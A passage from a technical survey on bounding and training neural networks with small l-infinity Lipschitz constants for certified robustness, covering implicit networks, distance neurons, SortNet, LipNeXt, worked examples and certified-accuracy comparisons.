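| Global constant | 1.5 |
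| Exact local constant, single box | 2.5 |
| Direct bound, separate range for each neuron | 3.25 |
| Direct bound, linear relaxation | 3.5 |
| Exact local constants, integrated | 4 |
| Exact minimum of the lead | 4 |

In a box of radius R larger than 2.5, each neuron's output is at most 2R − 5. Bounding the neurons separately gives f ≤ 2(2R − 5), which reaches 3 at R = 3.25. The linear relaxation takes into account that raising x₂ increases one neuron's pre-activation and decreases the other's, and gives f ≤ 3R − 7.5, which reaches 3 at R = 3.5.

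The integral does better than both relaxed direct bounds here, but only because it uses exact local constants. The entry-by-entry procedure gives a local constant of 3 instead of 2 beyond a radius of 2.5, and integrating its constants also certifies 3.5. So with relaxed bounds, neither the integral nor the direct bound is always better, though the direct bound is the natural first choice for a yes-or-no question.

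A local constant is more useful when there is no single decision to protect. It bounds the difference between the outputs at any two points in the box, not just between the center and another point. An engineer designing a controller can use it to bound how much the output can vary under sensor noise of any size up to ε, without first choosing a threshold.

### Monotonicity and other uses of Jacobian bounds

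The bounds on individual Jacobian entries can also show that an output always rises with an input, which is true if the corresponding entry is positive throughout the region. Shi and colleagues used this to check a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. The table shows the share of people for whom each method proved that the predicted score for high income rises with the feature.

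| Feature | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity for capital gains and losses. This does not follow from the figures, because the method may fail to prove monotonicity even where it holds. A gradient with the wrong sign at some point in the region around a person's input would prove that monotonicity fails for that person.

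Zhang and colleagues used the signs to study where gradients can vanish. If at least one entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout a region, the gradient is never zero there, so an attack that follows it cannot get stuck at a flat point. They tested MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer and leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. They found no flat point anywhere for two layers, but the region they could prove free of flat points shrank steadily as they increased the depth to ten layers.

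## Building and training networks with a small l-infinity constant

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small, and for many image classifiers the resulting bounds are too large to certify robustness to changing each pixel by even one 8-bit level. A designer can instead control the constant by adding a computable bound on it to the training loss as a penalty, or by building the network from layers whose constants are fixed in advance.

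To increase the certified radius, margin / (2L), training has to raise the margin relative to the constant L. A small constant is not enough, because dividing every score by 100 divides both L and every margin by 100, which leaves the radius unchanged.

### Implicit networks

NEMON (Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Network) is a method by Jafarpour and colleagues for training implicit networks with a small l-infinity constant. An implicit network with input u has a hidden state x that solves

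x = Φ(Ax + Bu),

and its output is y = Cx + Du. Here A, B, C and D are weight matrices, and Φ applies an activation function such as the ReLU to each entry. The network is equivalent to an infinitely deep one that uses the same weights in every layer. The equation may have no solution or several, so the designer needs a condition on A that guarantees exactly one.

NEMON uses the l-infinity matrix measure for this:

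μ(A) = the largest value, over all rows i, of aᵢᵢ + the sum of |aᵢⱼ| over j ≠ i.

The measure μ(A) differs from the l-infinity norm of A only in that the diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a large negative diagonal entry lowers the measure but raises the norm. If μ(A) is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for every input.

A program can find the solution by repeatedly replacing x with (1 − α)x + αΦ(Ax + Bu), for a small enough α. If neuron i has slope sᵢ, the diagonal entry in row i of this step's Jacobian is 1 − α + αsᵢaᵢᵢ. For small α this entry is positive even if aᵢᵢ is very negative, so it equals its absolute value. The absolute values in the row then add up to at most 1 − α(1 − μ₊), where μ₊ is the larger of μ(A) and 0. This bound is less than 1, so each step brings any two candidate solutions closer together.

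The same measure gives an upper bound on the l-infinity constant:

L ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖C‖ / (1 − μ₊) + ‖D‖,

where each norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. To see why, suppose that no input changes by more than δ, and that the hidden entry that changes most rises by m. The value entering its activation function rises by at most μm + ‖B‖δ, and the activation does not enlarge this. So m ≤ μ₊m + ‖B‖δ, which gives m ≤ ‖B‖δ/(1 − μ₊). The matrices C and D then determine how far the output can move.

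The published bound is looser than necessary when the measure μ is negative. If the activation passes on a fraction s of the rise, then m ≤ s‖B‖δ/(1 − sμ). The right-hand side is largest at s = 1, so the denominator can be 1 − μ whatever the sign of μ.

Here is a network with two hidden neurons:

x₁ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ + u₁)  
x₂ = max(0, 0.5x₂ + u₂)  
y = x₁ + x₂

The rows of A give −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. The norms of B and C are 1 and 2, and D is zero, so the bound is 1 × 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. When both neurons are on, y = 0.5u₁ + 3.5u₂, so the true constant is also 4. If the output is x₁ − x₂ instead, the bound is still 4 but the true constant is 2, because the formula does not account for the cancellation.

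The earlier implicit deep learning model of El Ghaoui and colleagues requires the norm of A to be below 1, which excludes this network, where the norm is 2.5. Averaging is necessary here because, with u = (1, 1) and a start at x = (0, 2), applying the equation directly makes x₁ alternate between 4 and 0 forever. One averaged step with α = 1/2 gives the solution, x₁ = 2.

To keep the measure at or below a chosen γ < 1 during training, Jafarpour and colleagues write

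A = T − diag(row sums of |T|) + γI,

where T can be any square matrix. The off-diagonal entries of A are those of T, and the subtraction cancels their contribution to the measure, so gradient descent can change T freely without breaking the condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, x₁ = max(0, 2x₂ + u₁) and x₂ = max(0, u₂) always have a unique solution, since x₂ does not depend on x₁, but the measure is 2. Giving each hidden entry a positive scale ηᵢ multiplies each |aᵢⱼ| by ηⱼ/ηᵢ, and choosing η = (4, 1) lowers the measure to 0.5. However, the bound in *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) is then multiplied by the largest scale divided by the smallest. For the output y = x₁ + x₂, the bound is 16, four times the true constant.

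### Penalizing the bound

To train for robustness, Jafarpour and colleagues add the bound, multiplied by a factor λ, to the training loss. They replace the product ‖B‖ · ‖C‖ with (‖B‖² + ‖C‖²)/2, which is never smaller and is easier to optimize.

With 100 hidden neurons and no penalty, NEMON had an average accuracy of 97.7% on MNIST. The implicit deep learning model reached 97.2%, and MON, a similar network that limits the l2 version of the matrix measure, reached 97.6%. A penalty with λ = 10⁻⁵ cut NEMON's Lipschitz bound by a factor of about 100. The certified radii may have grown by less than that, because margins can shrink too.

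NEMON was also less sensitive than either model it was compared with to an attack that moves every pixel toward its inverted value, and a stronger penalty made it more resistant. This attack uses a fixed direction for each image, so resisting it is only weak evidence of worst-case robustness. Projected gradient descent is a better test, and on CIFAR-10 NEMON was more robust to it than MON, with and without the penalty. NEMON also had higher certified accuracy, but some of that advantage may arise because MON's l-infinity certificate was converted from an l2 bound.

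The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed for one hidden layer can also serve as a penalty. Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be slow, but training only needs some valid bound. If M is the symmetric N × N matrix of coefficients in the sum that the relaxation maximizes, then for any numbers c₁, …, c_N the maximum is at most

c₁ + … + c_N + N × (the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c)).

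Gradient descent can adjust the numbers c along with the network's weights, and the best choice of c gives the relaxation's exact value. Each step requires only a largest eigenvalue, which takes much less computation than solving the relaxation in full.

### Limiting each layer's row sums

The most direct way to bound the constant in advance is to require the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix to sum to at most 1, and every activation function to have slopes between −1 and 1. No layer can then enlarge an l-infinity change, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls this a standard Lipschitz network. Multiplying the network's output by K changes the bound to K.

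With ReLUs, the row-sum limit excludes even very simple functions. The absolute value function has a constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so their product is 2. Halving the output weights satisfies the limit, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|. Huster and colleagues proved in 2018 that no ReLU network within the limit can approximate the absolute value function, as Anil and colleagues report.

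This is because a neuron's slopes at any two inputs can differ by at most 1, while |x| has slopes of −1 and 1, which differ by 2. The input x has a slope of 1 everywhere. A ReLU either keeps a slope or sets it to 0, so slopes between −1 and 1 that differ by at most 1 still do so afterward. A weighted sum within the limit cannot increase the largest slope or the largest difference between slopes, so both bounds hold in every layer. On the interval from −1 to 1, the closest such a network can get to |x| is |x|/2 + 1/4, which is off by 1/4 at both ends and in the middle.

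### The limits of elementwise activations

Using |x| as the activation function solves this problem for one input. Zhang and colleagues show that with more inputs, no activation function applied separately to each neuron is enough, however large the network is.

A simple case is the logical OR of d variables that are each 0 or 1. The known examples are the all-zero point, labeled "no", and the d points with a single 1, labeled "yes". Any two of these points are at l-infinity distance 1, so a nearest-neighbor classifier, which picks the class of the closest example, can certify a radius of 1/2 at each of them.

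In a standard Lipschitz network, if each of the d inputs is switched on alone, starting from all zeros, the absolute changes in any neuron's value add up to at most 1 over the d cases. In the first layer, switching on input i changes a neuron's weighted sum by wᵢ, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The activation function cannot enlarge any of these changes. A neuron in the next layer combines the first layer's values with weights that satisfy the same bound, so its total is also at most 1. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the scores.

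The difference between the two scores therefore has a total of at most 2, so for some input i it changes by at most 2/d. If the network classifies both points correctly, the difference changes sign between them, so the two margins add up to at most 2/d. One margin is therefore at most 1/d, and the certified radius at that point is at most 1/(2d). For 784 inputs, this is about 0.0006, compared with 0.5 for the nearest-neighbor classifier.

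Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit of 1/(2d) for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including AND, XOR and majority. They suggest that this limit explains why standard Lipschitz networks perform poorly on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white.

They also prove that, for every k, such a network's approximation of the k-th largest of d inputs has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) somewhere in the unit cube. A constant output of 1/2 has a maximum error of 1/2, so with many inputs the best such network is hardly better than a constant.

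A certificate computed from NEMON's Lipschitz bound cannot exceed 1/(2d) on the OR data either. If S is the largest total for any hidden neuron, the argument that gave the Lipschitz bound also gives S ≤ ‖B‖/(1 − μ₊), so the changes in an output add up to no more than the Lipschitz bound.

### Sorting activations

A layer can avoid the limit by letting its neurons interact. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which sorts values within groups of neurons. Sorting does not enlarge an l-infinity change. Let v be the k-th largest value in a group, so that k values are at least v. If none of them falls by more than ε, all k are still at least v − ε, so the k-th largest value cannot fall by more than ε. The same argument works for a rise.

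GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin. It returns the larger and smaller value of each pair. A network with MaxMin can compute the absolute value exactly, as max(x, −x). Its first layer has weights 1 and −1 in separate rows, and its last layer selects the larger value, so the layer product is 1.

Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks with limited row sums can approximate any function with an l-infinity constant of 1 on a bounded region. The main step is to show that a third such network can compute the maximum or minimum of the outputs of any two. Placing the two networks side by side leaves every row sum unchanged, and one more MaxMin layer then compares their outputs. This construction fails in l2 because stacking two matrices can increase the largest singular value.

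But the network may have to be very deep. Zhang and colleagues show that a MaxMin network needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate the maximum of d inputs, however wide it is. With 784 inputs, it needs at least 11 layers, and a four-layer network, the deepest used in earlier experiments, has an error of at least 0.495 somewhere in the unit cube. Representing every Boolean function of d inputs requires a depth proportional to d. Using larger groups reduces the depth needed, but sorting them is slower and the network is harder to train.

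In a comparison by Bohang Zhang and colleagues, GroupSort reached a certified accuracy of only 2% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3. The training target may be partly responsible. Anil and colleagues fixed the Lipschitz constant L at 1,000 and used a loss that stops decreasing once the margin reaches 1,000a, where a is 0.1 or 0.3. Even with a = 0.3, the target margin of 300 certifies a radius of only 0.15 under the correct condition, margin > 2Lε.

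### Distance neurons

Bohang Zhang and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance. An l-infinity-distance neuron with parameters w and b computes

h(x) = ‖x − w‖ + b,

where the norm is the largest absolute entry. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − w‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − w‖, so h(x) − h(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖. Swapping x and y gives the same limit in the other direction. No neuron in a layer can therefore change by more than the largest change in its inputs. The layer has an l-infinity constant of at most 1, and so does any stack of such layers.

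An l-infinity distance neuron, which outputs ‖x − w‖∞ + b, has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1 for any w and b, so training doesn't need to constrain them. The neuron is nonlinear, so it needs no activation function. With w = b = 0 and a single input, it computes |x|. If every entry of w is −c and b = −c, it computes the largest input, as long as no input is below −c. One neuron can therefore compute OR on 0/1 inputs with a certified radius of 1/2, the largest possible.

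Two layers are enough to exactly represent any Boolean function, or the k-th largest input on a bounded region. Zhang and colleagues prove this by writing the function as an OR of ANDs. The construction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, since the XOR of d inputs has 2ᵈ⁻¹ terms in this form.

Another two-layer construction fits any set of labeled examples whose classes are far enough apart. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) give each training example a hidden neuron that computes the input's distance from that example. The second layer scores each class as minus the distance to its nearest example. If examples of different classes are always more than 2r apart, every training example has a margin of more than 2r and a certified radius of at least r. The value of r is 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10,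 both above the perturbation sizes usually tested, 0.3 and 8/255.

In principle, a global constant of 1 is therefore enough to certify every training example at those sizes. However, the construction memorizes the training data and provides no guarantee about accuracy on new images.

### Training distance networks

Distance neurons are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference affects the output. The gradient is zero for all the others. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in a full pass through the training data.

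They therefore began with a smoother distance, the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ, which responds to every input. They gradually raised p from 8 to 1,000 and finished with the l-infinity distance.

Other standard techniques needed changes. Batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the values in a layer, can increase the constant, so only the shift was kept. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the l2 norm of the weights, gave worse results, so the matching p-norm was used instead. To make deeper networks trainable, one weight in each neuron was set to −10 at the start, so that the neuron initially copies one neuron of the previous layer.

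In the follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues identified another problem with the smoother distance. If all d inputs change by ε, the p-norm of the change is d^(1/p) · ε, so a layer's l-infinity constant can be as large as d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, with 3,072 inputs and 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer, the product of these factors is about 570 at p = 8 but only 1.05 at p = 1,000. A margin that looks large early in training, when p is small, may therefore indicate very little robustness once p has grown.

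The original training used a hinge loss, which penalizes margins below a threshold and ignores larger ones. The threshold was 80/255, five times the margin that a certificate at 8/255 requires. By the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images reached it, so the loss was in effect raising the average margin over all images, including those that already had certificates and those that had no chance of getting one. However, lowering the threshold made even the training results worse.

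The follow-up paper starts with a cross-entropy loss, which encourages correct classification regardless of the network's Lipschitz constant. As p grows, it shifts to a hinge loss that focuses on correctly classified images. With the same architecture, this change raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

### Certified accuracies

Zhang and colleagues developed SortNet from their Boolean results. It combines sorting with distance neurons. Each neuron adds its own bias to every input, takes the absolute values, sorts them, and computes a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. If all the weight is on the largest value, the result is a distance neuron.

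Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, but giving the i-th largest value a weight of (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹ makes it possible to avoid sorting during training. Instead, each neuron drops each value with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left. The i-th largest value is the output only if it is kept and all the larger ones are dropped, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹, so the average output equals the weighted sum.

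The table shows certified accuracies for l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A dash means no figure.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GroupSort | 2.0% | – |
| Distance network | 92.64% | 33.30% |
| Distance network with an ordinary head | 93.09% | 35.42% |
| Distance network with the later training method | – | 40.06% |
| SortNet | 93.40% | 40.39% |

The third row describes a hybrid network, which produced the 2021 figures given earlier for this line of work. Its distance layers output features that change by at most ε, and a small conventional network classifies them. The certificate relies on both the Lipschitz constant of the distance layers and the computed range of every neuron in the conventional network.

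Certification lowers ordinary accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The pure distance network correctly classified 98.54% of unaltered MNIST images but only 56.80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 33.30% and its accuracy under projected gradient descent was 37.46%. A better certificate could therefore raise certified accuracy by only about four points, so most of the loss comes from the classifier itself.

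In 2022, SortNet also reached 56.94% on CIFAR-10 for the smaller limit of 2/255. With an ordinary head, it reached 18.18% on TinyImageNet and 9.54% on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, both for changes of up to 1/255.

### Why l2 networks have grown larger

Networks with a fixed l2 constant have become much larger. *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), describes models with one and two billion parameters, compared with about 120 million in the six-layer distance network for CIFAR-10.

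On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 41.2% for l2 changes of up to 36/255. A version trained for larger changes reaches 22.4% at an l2 radius of 1. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, so an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.66/255.

CIFAR-10 allows a closer comparison. A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an l2 radius of 108/255. Dividing this radius by √3072 gives an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255. SortNet, which is four years older, is slightly better for widespread perturbations, with 56.94% at 2/255. But the LipNeXt certificate covers many changes that SortNet's does not, such as larger changes to a few pixels. The LipNeXt model's accuracy on unaltered images is 92.7%.

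One reason for the difference in size is that far more linear layers preserve l2 distances than l-infinity distances. Hu and colleagues build LipNeXt from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its l2 length. These layers use the full Lipschitz constant allowed, and the product of the layers' constants stays a tight bound at any depth. Training can also move smoothly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Hu and colleagues multiply the current matrix by another one close to the identity. They compute this second matrix with a few matrix multiplications and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

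The only square matrices that preserve the l-infinity norm of every vector are those that reorder its entries and flip some of their signs. To preserve a change to input j alone, column j must contain a 1 or −1. The absolute values in each row can sum to at most 1, so the rest of that row must be zero. Each column therefore needs a different row, and all the other entries in the matrix are zero. Gradient descent has no continuous path from one such matrix to another that stays among them. Any other square linear layer within the row-sum limit shrinks some changes, and a stack of these layers can shrink them further.

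A 45-degree rotation has norm 1 in l2, so an l2 network can combine it with an elementwise absolute value to compute the larger of two inputs. LipNeXt relies on this, applying the absolute value to some of its neurons and leaving the others unchanged. In l-infinity, where the norm is the largest absolute row sum, the same rotation has norm √2 and exceeds the limit of 1. An l-infinity network needs sorting or distance operations instead, which are harder to optimize.

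Hardware may also matter. LipNeXt consists mostly of matrix multiplications and shifts, and it trains stably in 16-bit arithmetic, which current processors handle efficiently. A distance layer computes maxima of differences, so it cannot use the same matrix routines.

These reasons are partly inference, because none of the papers trains an l-infinity design and an l2 design at the same large scale. The l-infinity designs may not have reached their limit yet. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger SortNet did noticeably better on ImageNet than a smaller one, and expected further gains from size. Their largest ImageNet model took four days to train on two GPUs.

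Most other research on fixed-constant networks also uses l2. The layer designs in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues limit the largest singular value of a weight matrix through a penalty, a formula for the weights or a special optimizer. Brau and colleagues also point out that standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs in any of these norms. LipNeXt does not use attention.

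### Training the layer product to be tight

Penalizing a loose bound can also make it tighter, because many sets of weights compute nearly the same function, and training can find one with a smaller bound. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the layer product in the l2 norm. They minimize the training loss plus a multiple of the product, and adjust the multiplier until the product is close to a chosen target.

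In a ReLU network, the layer product can change while the function stays the same. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but can change both layers' norms. On a three-layer MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues reduced the l2 layer product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for better scales. A semidefinite method took almost five minutes to reach 17.88.

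One pass through the network finds the best neuron scales for the l-infinity norm. Starting from the first layer, each hidden neuron is rescaled so that the absolute values of its incoming weights sum to 1, and its outgoing weights are multiplied by the factor removed. Every hidden layer then has norm 1, so the product of the layer norms equals the norm of the last layer. This equals the bound given by the norm of the product of the weight matrices, with every entry replaced by its absolute value. No other scaling gives a smaller product of layer norms, because that product is never below this bound and rescaling doesn't change the bound.

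Kuang and colleagues also replace the ReLU with a pair of outputs, cos x and sin x. The steepest slope of a·cos x + b·sin x is √(a² + b²), the l2 norm of the weights (a, b), so the l2 bound is exact when there is one hidden value. The l-infinity bound uses |a| + |b|, which can be up to √2 times the true value.

The tests on MNIST used ten limits on the l2 constant, from 10 to 100. The method had the lowest training loss for seven of them, and at the limit of 100 its loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, a leading design based on semidefinite bounds. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the lower training loss made little practical difference. The comparison doesn't show whether certified accuracy improved.

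Training cannot make the l-infinity layer product tight for every function. By the argument about OR, if a network has elementwise activations and a layer product of K, the output changes from switching on each of its d inputs alone add up to at most K. The maximum of the inputs changes by 1 each time, so a network that computes it must have a layer product of at least d, although the true constant is 1. For the maximum of 784 pixels, the bound is at least 784 times too large whatever the weights are. The same holds for sine and cosine outputs, since each depends on only one neuron's input.

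A network with a skip connection can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the ReLU has slope s, the gradient is (1 − s, s), whose l1 norm is 1 for every s between 0 and 1. The formal constant is therefore exactly 1, so penalizing it, unlike penalizing the layer product, would not push training away from this function.

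## Judging when the bound is informative about robustness

A bound on the l-infinity constant can be nearly exact and still certify very little. For example, for the MNIST network with 16 hidden neurons from the comparison of global bounds, the semidefinite relaxation gave a bound of 185 for the digit-8 score, within 6% of the exact formal constant of 175. If the other scores have similar constants, certifying a change of 0.1 in every pixel requires a margin of more than 2 × 185 × 0.1 = 37, and using the exact constant would only reduce this to 35.

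Ordinary training does little to encourage such margins. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to e raised to its score. A margin of 37 would make the top class about 10¹⁶ times as probable as the second. The usual training loss is close to zero at much smaller margins. If the top class's score exceeds each of the other nine by 10, the loss is only about 0.0004.

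A margin of 10 certifies a radius of 6.9/255 with the bound of 185, and the exact constant increases this only to 7.3/255. This agrees with a general remark by Brau and colleagues that a better estimate of the constant does not automatically give large certificates, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the inputs.

A loose bound can also be useful. Suppose a network has a true constant of 1, a computed bound of 3 and a margin of 1. The bound is three times too large, but it still certifies changes of up to 0.167, or about 42/255.

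Tightness and usefulness therefore need separate checks. An assessor can check tightness from the ratio of the upper bound to a sampled lower bound, and usefulness from the size of the certified radius. If the bound is already tight but the radius is too small, refining the global bound further will not help. The assessor can still try a local bound or a bound on the score difference. If those also give too small a radius, the network needs different training.

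### Units and scale

The bound of 185 assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and applies to the scores. The same network has very different constants in other units.

| Inputs and outputs | Upper bound | Margin needed for a change of 10% of the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1, scores | 185 | 37 |
| Pixels from 0 to 255, scores | 0.73 | 37 |
| Pixels from 0 to 1, scores divided by 100 | 1.85 | 0.37 |
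| Pixels from 0 to 1, probabilities | 92.5 | 18.5 |

A constant of 0.73 describes the same network, even though it looks harmless. Preprocessing causes a similar problem. If the software divides every pixel by a standard deviation of 0.25 before passing it to the network, the constant with respect to the original pixels is 4 times the constant computed for the network alone.

The last row of the table uses the l-infinity constant of the softmax. If class i has probability pᵢ, the absolute values in row i of the softmax's Jacobian add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The bound for the probabilities is therefore half the bound for the scores. But two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so no image can have the required margin of 18.5. Certificates should use the scores, because the largest radius certifiable from the probabilities with this bound is 1/185, or 1.4/255.

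The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that earlier papers wrongly gave the Lipschitz constants of the sigmoid and the softmax as 1. The correct l2 values are 1/4 and 1/2. In a network with five sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the layer-product bound 1,024 times larger than necessary. The survey uses "Lipschitz constant" to mean the l2 constant unless it says otherwise, so readers should not assume l-infinity when no norm is given.

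Interpreting a Lipschitz constant requires the distribution of margins, not just their average. Suppose the bound is 10 and the perturbation limit is 0.03, so that a certificate needs a margin above 0.6. If half the test images have a margin of 2 and the other half have a margin near zero, the average is about 1, but only half the images can be certified. A plot of certified accuracy against perturbation size shows this fraction directly, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it. The horizontal axis still has to state the units of the input.

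### What a large constant proves

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small grids of weights called kernels across an image. They proved that large layer norms do not always lead to a large global Lipschitz constant, and that a large global constant does not always lead to large local constants near the data. This challenges the common belief that large layer norms make a network fragile, because the usual argument relies on both steps to conclude that small perturbations can change predictions.

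A network with large layer norms can still have a small global Lipschitz constant, because its layers can cancel each other. For example, ReLU(−c · ReLU(cx)) is 0 for every x and every positive c, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 however large its weights are.

A network with a large global constant can still be robust near the data. Liang and Huang prove that if inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some network classifies every input correctly under all perturbations up to ε, and that its global constant can be arbitrarily large. Their proof labels the classes with whole numbers and requires the output to be within 0.5 of the correct one, so the large constant does not come from just scaling up the scores.

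A robust classifier can have a large global Lipschitz constant. Suppose a classifier has one input, x, and its score is 1000x, clipped to between −1 and 1, with the sign deciding the class. If every data point has x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −1, each is at least 1 away from the decision boundary, but the global constant of 1,000 certifies a radius of only 0.001. The score is steep only between −0.001 and 0.001, where there are no data. The large constant is unnecessary here, because replacing 1000x with x gives the same predictions and a constant of 1, which certifies the full distance of 1 for the inputs at −1 and 1.

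They also point out that no function with a constant of 1 can fit 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, where the slope is as steep as −4. This matters if the output itself has to be accurate, but the example is less convincing for classification. A classifier could use 1/(4x), which has a constant of 1 on that interval, and divide its decision threshold by 4.

### Experiments on layer norms

For their experiments, Liang and Huang derived an exact formula for the l-infinity norm of a convolutional layer. The norm equals the largest sum of absolute kernel weights for any output channel, if the kernel fits inside the image at some position. With 64 input channels, 3 × 3 kernels and weights of typical size 0.05, the norm is about 29. On a layer with 512 input and 256 output channels, computing this norm 100 times took 0.018 seconds, while two exact methods for the l2 norm took 255 and 523 seconds.

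They then trained four kinds of CNN on CIFAR-10, with and without penalties on the layer norms. All these networks had almost no accuracy left under attacks of 4/255, so the comparison uses 1/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Network | No penalty | Weak l-infinity penalty | Strong l-infinity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 60.8% | 56.9% |
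| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 27.9% | 23.2% |

The strong penalty made all four networks less robust, while the weak one had mixed effects. Liang and Huang also trained the same architectures on adversarial examples, using three established methods. The resulting networks were far more robust, but their layers had l-infinity norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

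These results are good evidence against using layer norms as a measure of robustness. They are much weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant, because the comparison includes norms but not margins. For example, a penalty that halves the constant but cuts the margins to a third makes the certificates smaller.

The norms of individual layers may also mean little in these architectures. In their standard form, ResNet, SENet and RegNet follow each convolution with batch normalization. Doubling the weights of a convolution doubles both its norm and the spread of its outputs, but batch normalization divides by that spread, so the network computes almost the same function. A meaningful layer norm would have to include the batch normalization.

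Liang and Huang also attacked a network whose convolutions each have an l2 norm of at most 1. Its accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. But on CIFAR-10, changing every entry by 8/255 moves the input an l2 distance of 1.74. A small l2 constant offers little protection at that distance unless the margins are large, so the result is weak evidence about networks with a small l-infinity constant.

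Their explanation is that robustness depends on the local constant near the data, and that penalizing the norms can make it harder for a network to be flat there. This is plausible, but an assessor can't easily use the local constant instead, because computed local bounds for convolutional networks are also far too large unless training keeps them small.

### The law of robustness

A network may need a large constant if it is too small for its training data. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that, for most data sets, any two-layer network with k neurons that fits n data points perfectly has an l2 constant of at least some fixed multiple of √(n/k). Fitting the data takes only about one neuron for every d points, where d is the number of inputs to the network, but keeping the constant bounded as well takes about one neuron per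 point. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means about 16 neurons to fit the data and about 50,000 to also keep the constant bounded.

Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of this kind for a broad class of models in 2021. Dirksen and colleagues note that that theorem requires an exact fit to the training data, which robust training often does not produce. They also say the question is open for norms other than l2.

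*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) includes a version of the law for l-infinity perturbations, which applies to networks with bounded weights. For functions with one output, the l2 law also gives a lower bound on the l-infinity constant, because that constant is never smaller than the l2 constant. This bound may be much too low, though, since the l-infinity constant can be up to √d times as large as the l2 constant.

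*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of functions that fit n noisy points from any distribution on a bounded space. For neural networks with p parameters, the constant is at least of order √(n/p). For functions with any number of parameters, the worst-case constant is of order n^(1/d).

The second bound hardly matters for images, because with 50,000 images of 3,072 inputs each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. It can matter for sensor data. With a million noisy readings of three inputs each, n^(1/d) is 100, so a model of any size may have to be very steep to fit every reading. The remedy is to use a model that doesn't fit the noise.

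All these laws leave out constant factors, so they cannot give the minimum Lipschitz constant of a particular network. They are more useful for spotting reported constants that may be wrong. If a small network fits a large, noisy data set perfectly and its developers report a very small constant, an assessor should check the units and the proof.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the main alternative to Lipschitz certificates under l-infinity perturbations. It is the simplest way to bound the class scores directly, and it propagates only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network.

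Interval bounds are never worse than the layer-product bound, because each neuron's range widens by at most its own row sum rather than the largest row sum in the layer. They are often much tighter, since neurons that stay off contribute nothing. They can be tighter or looser than a semidefinite bound.

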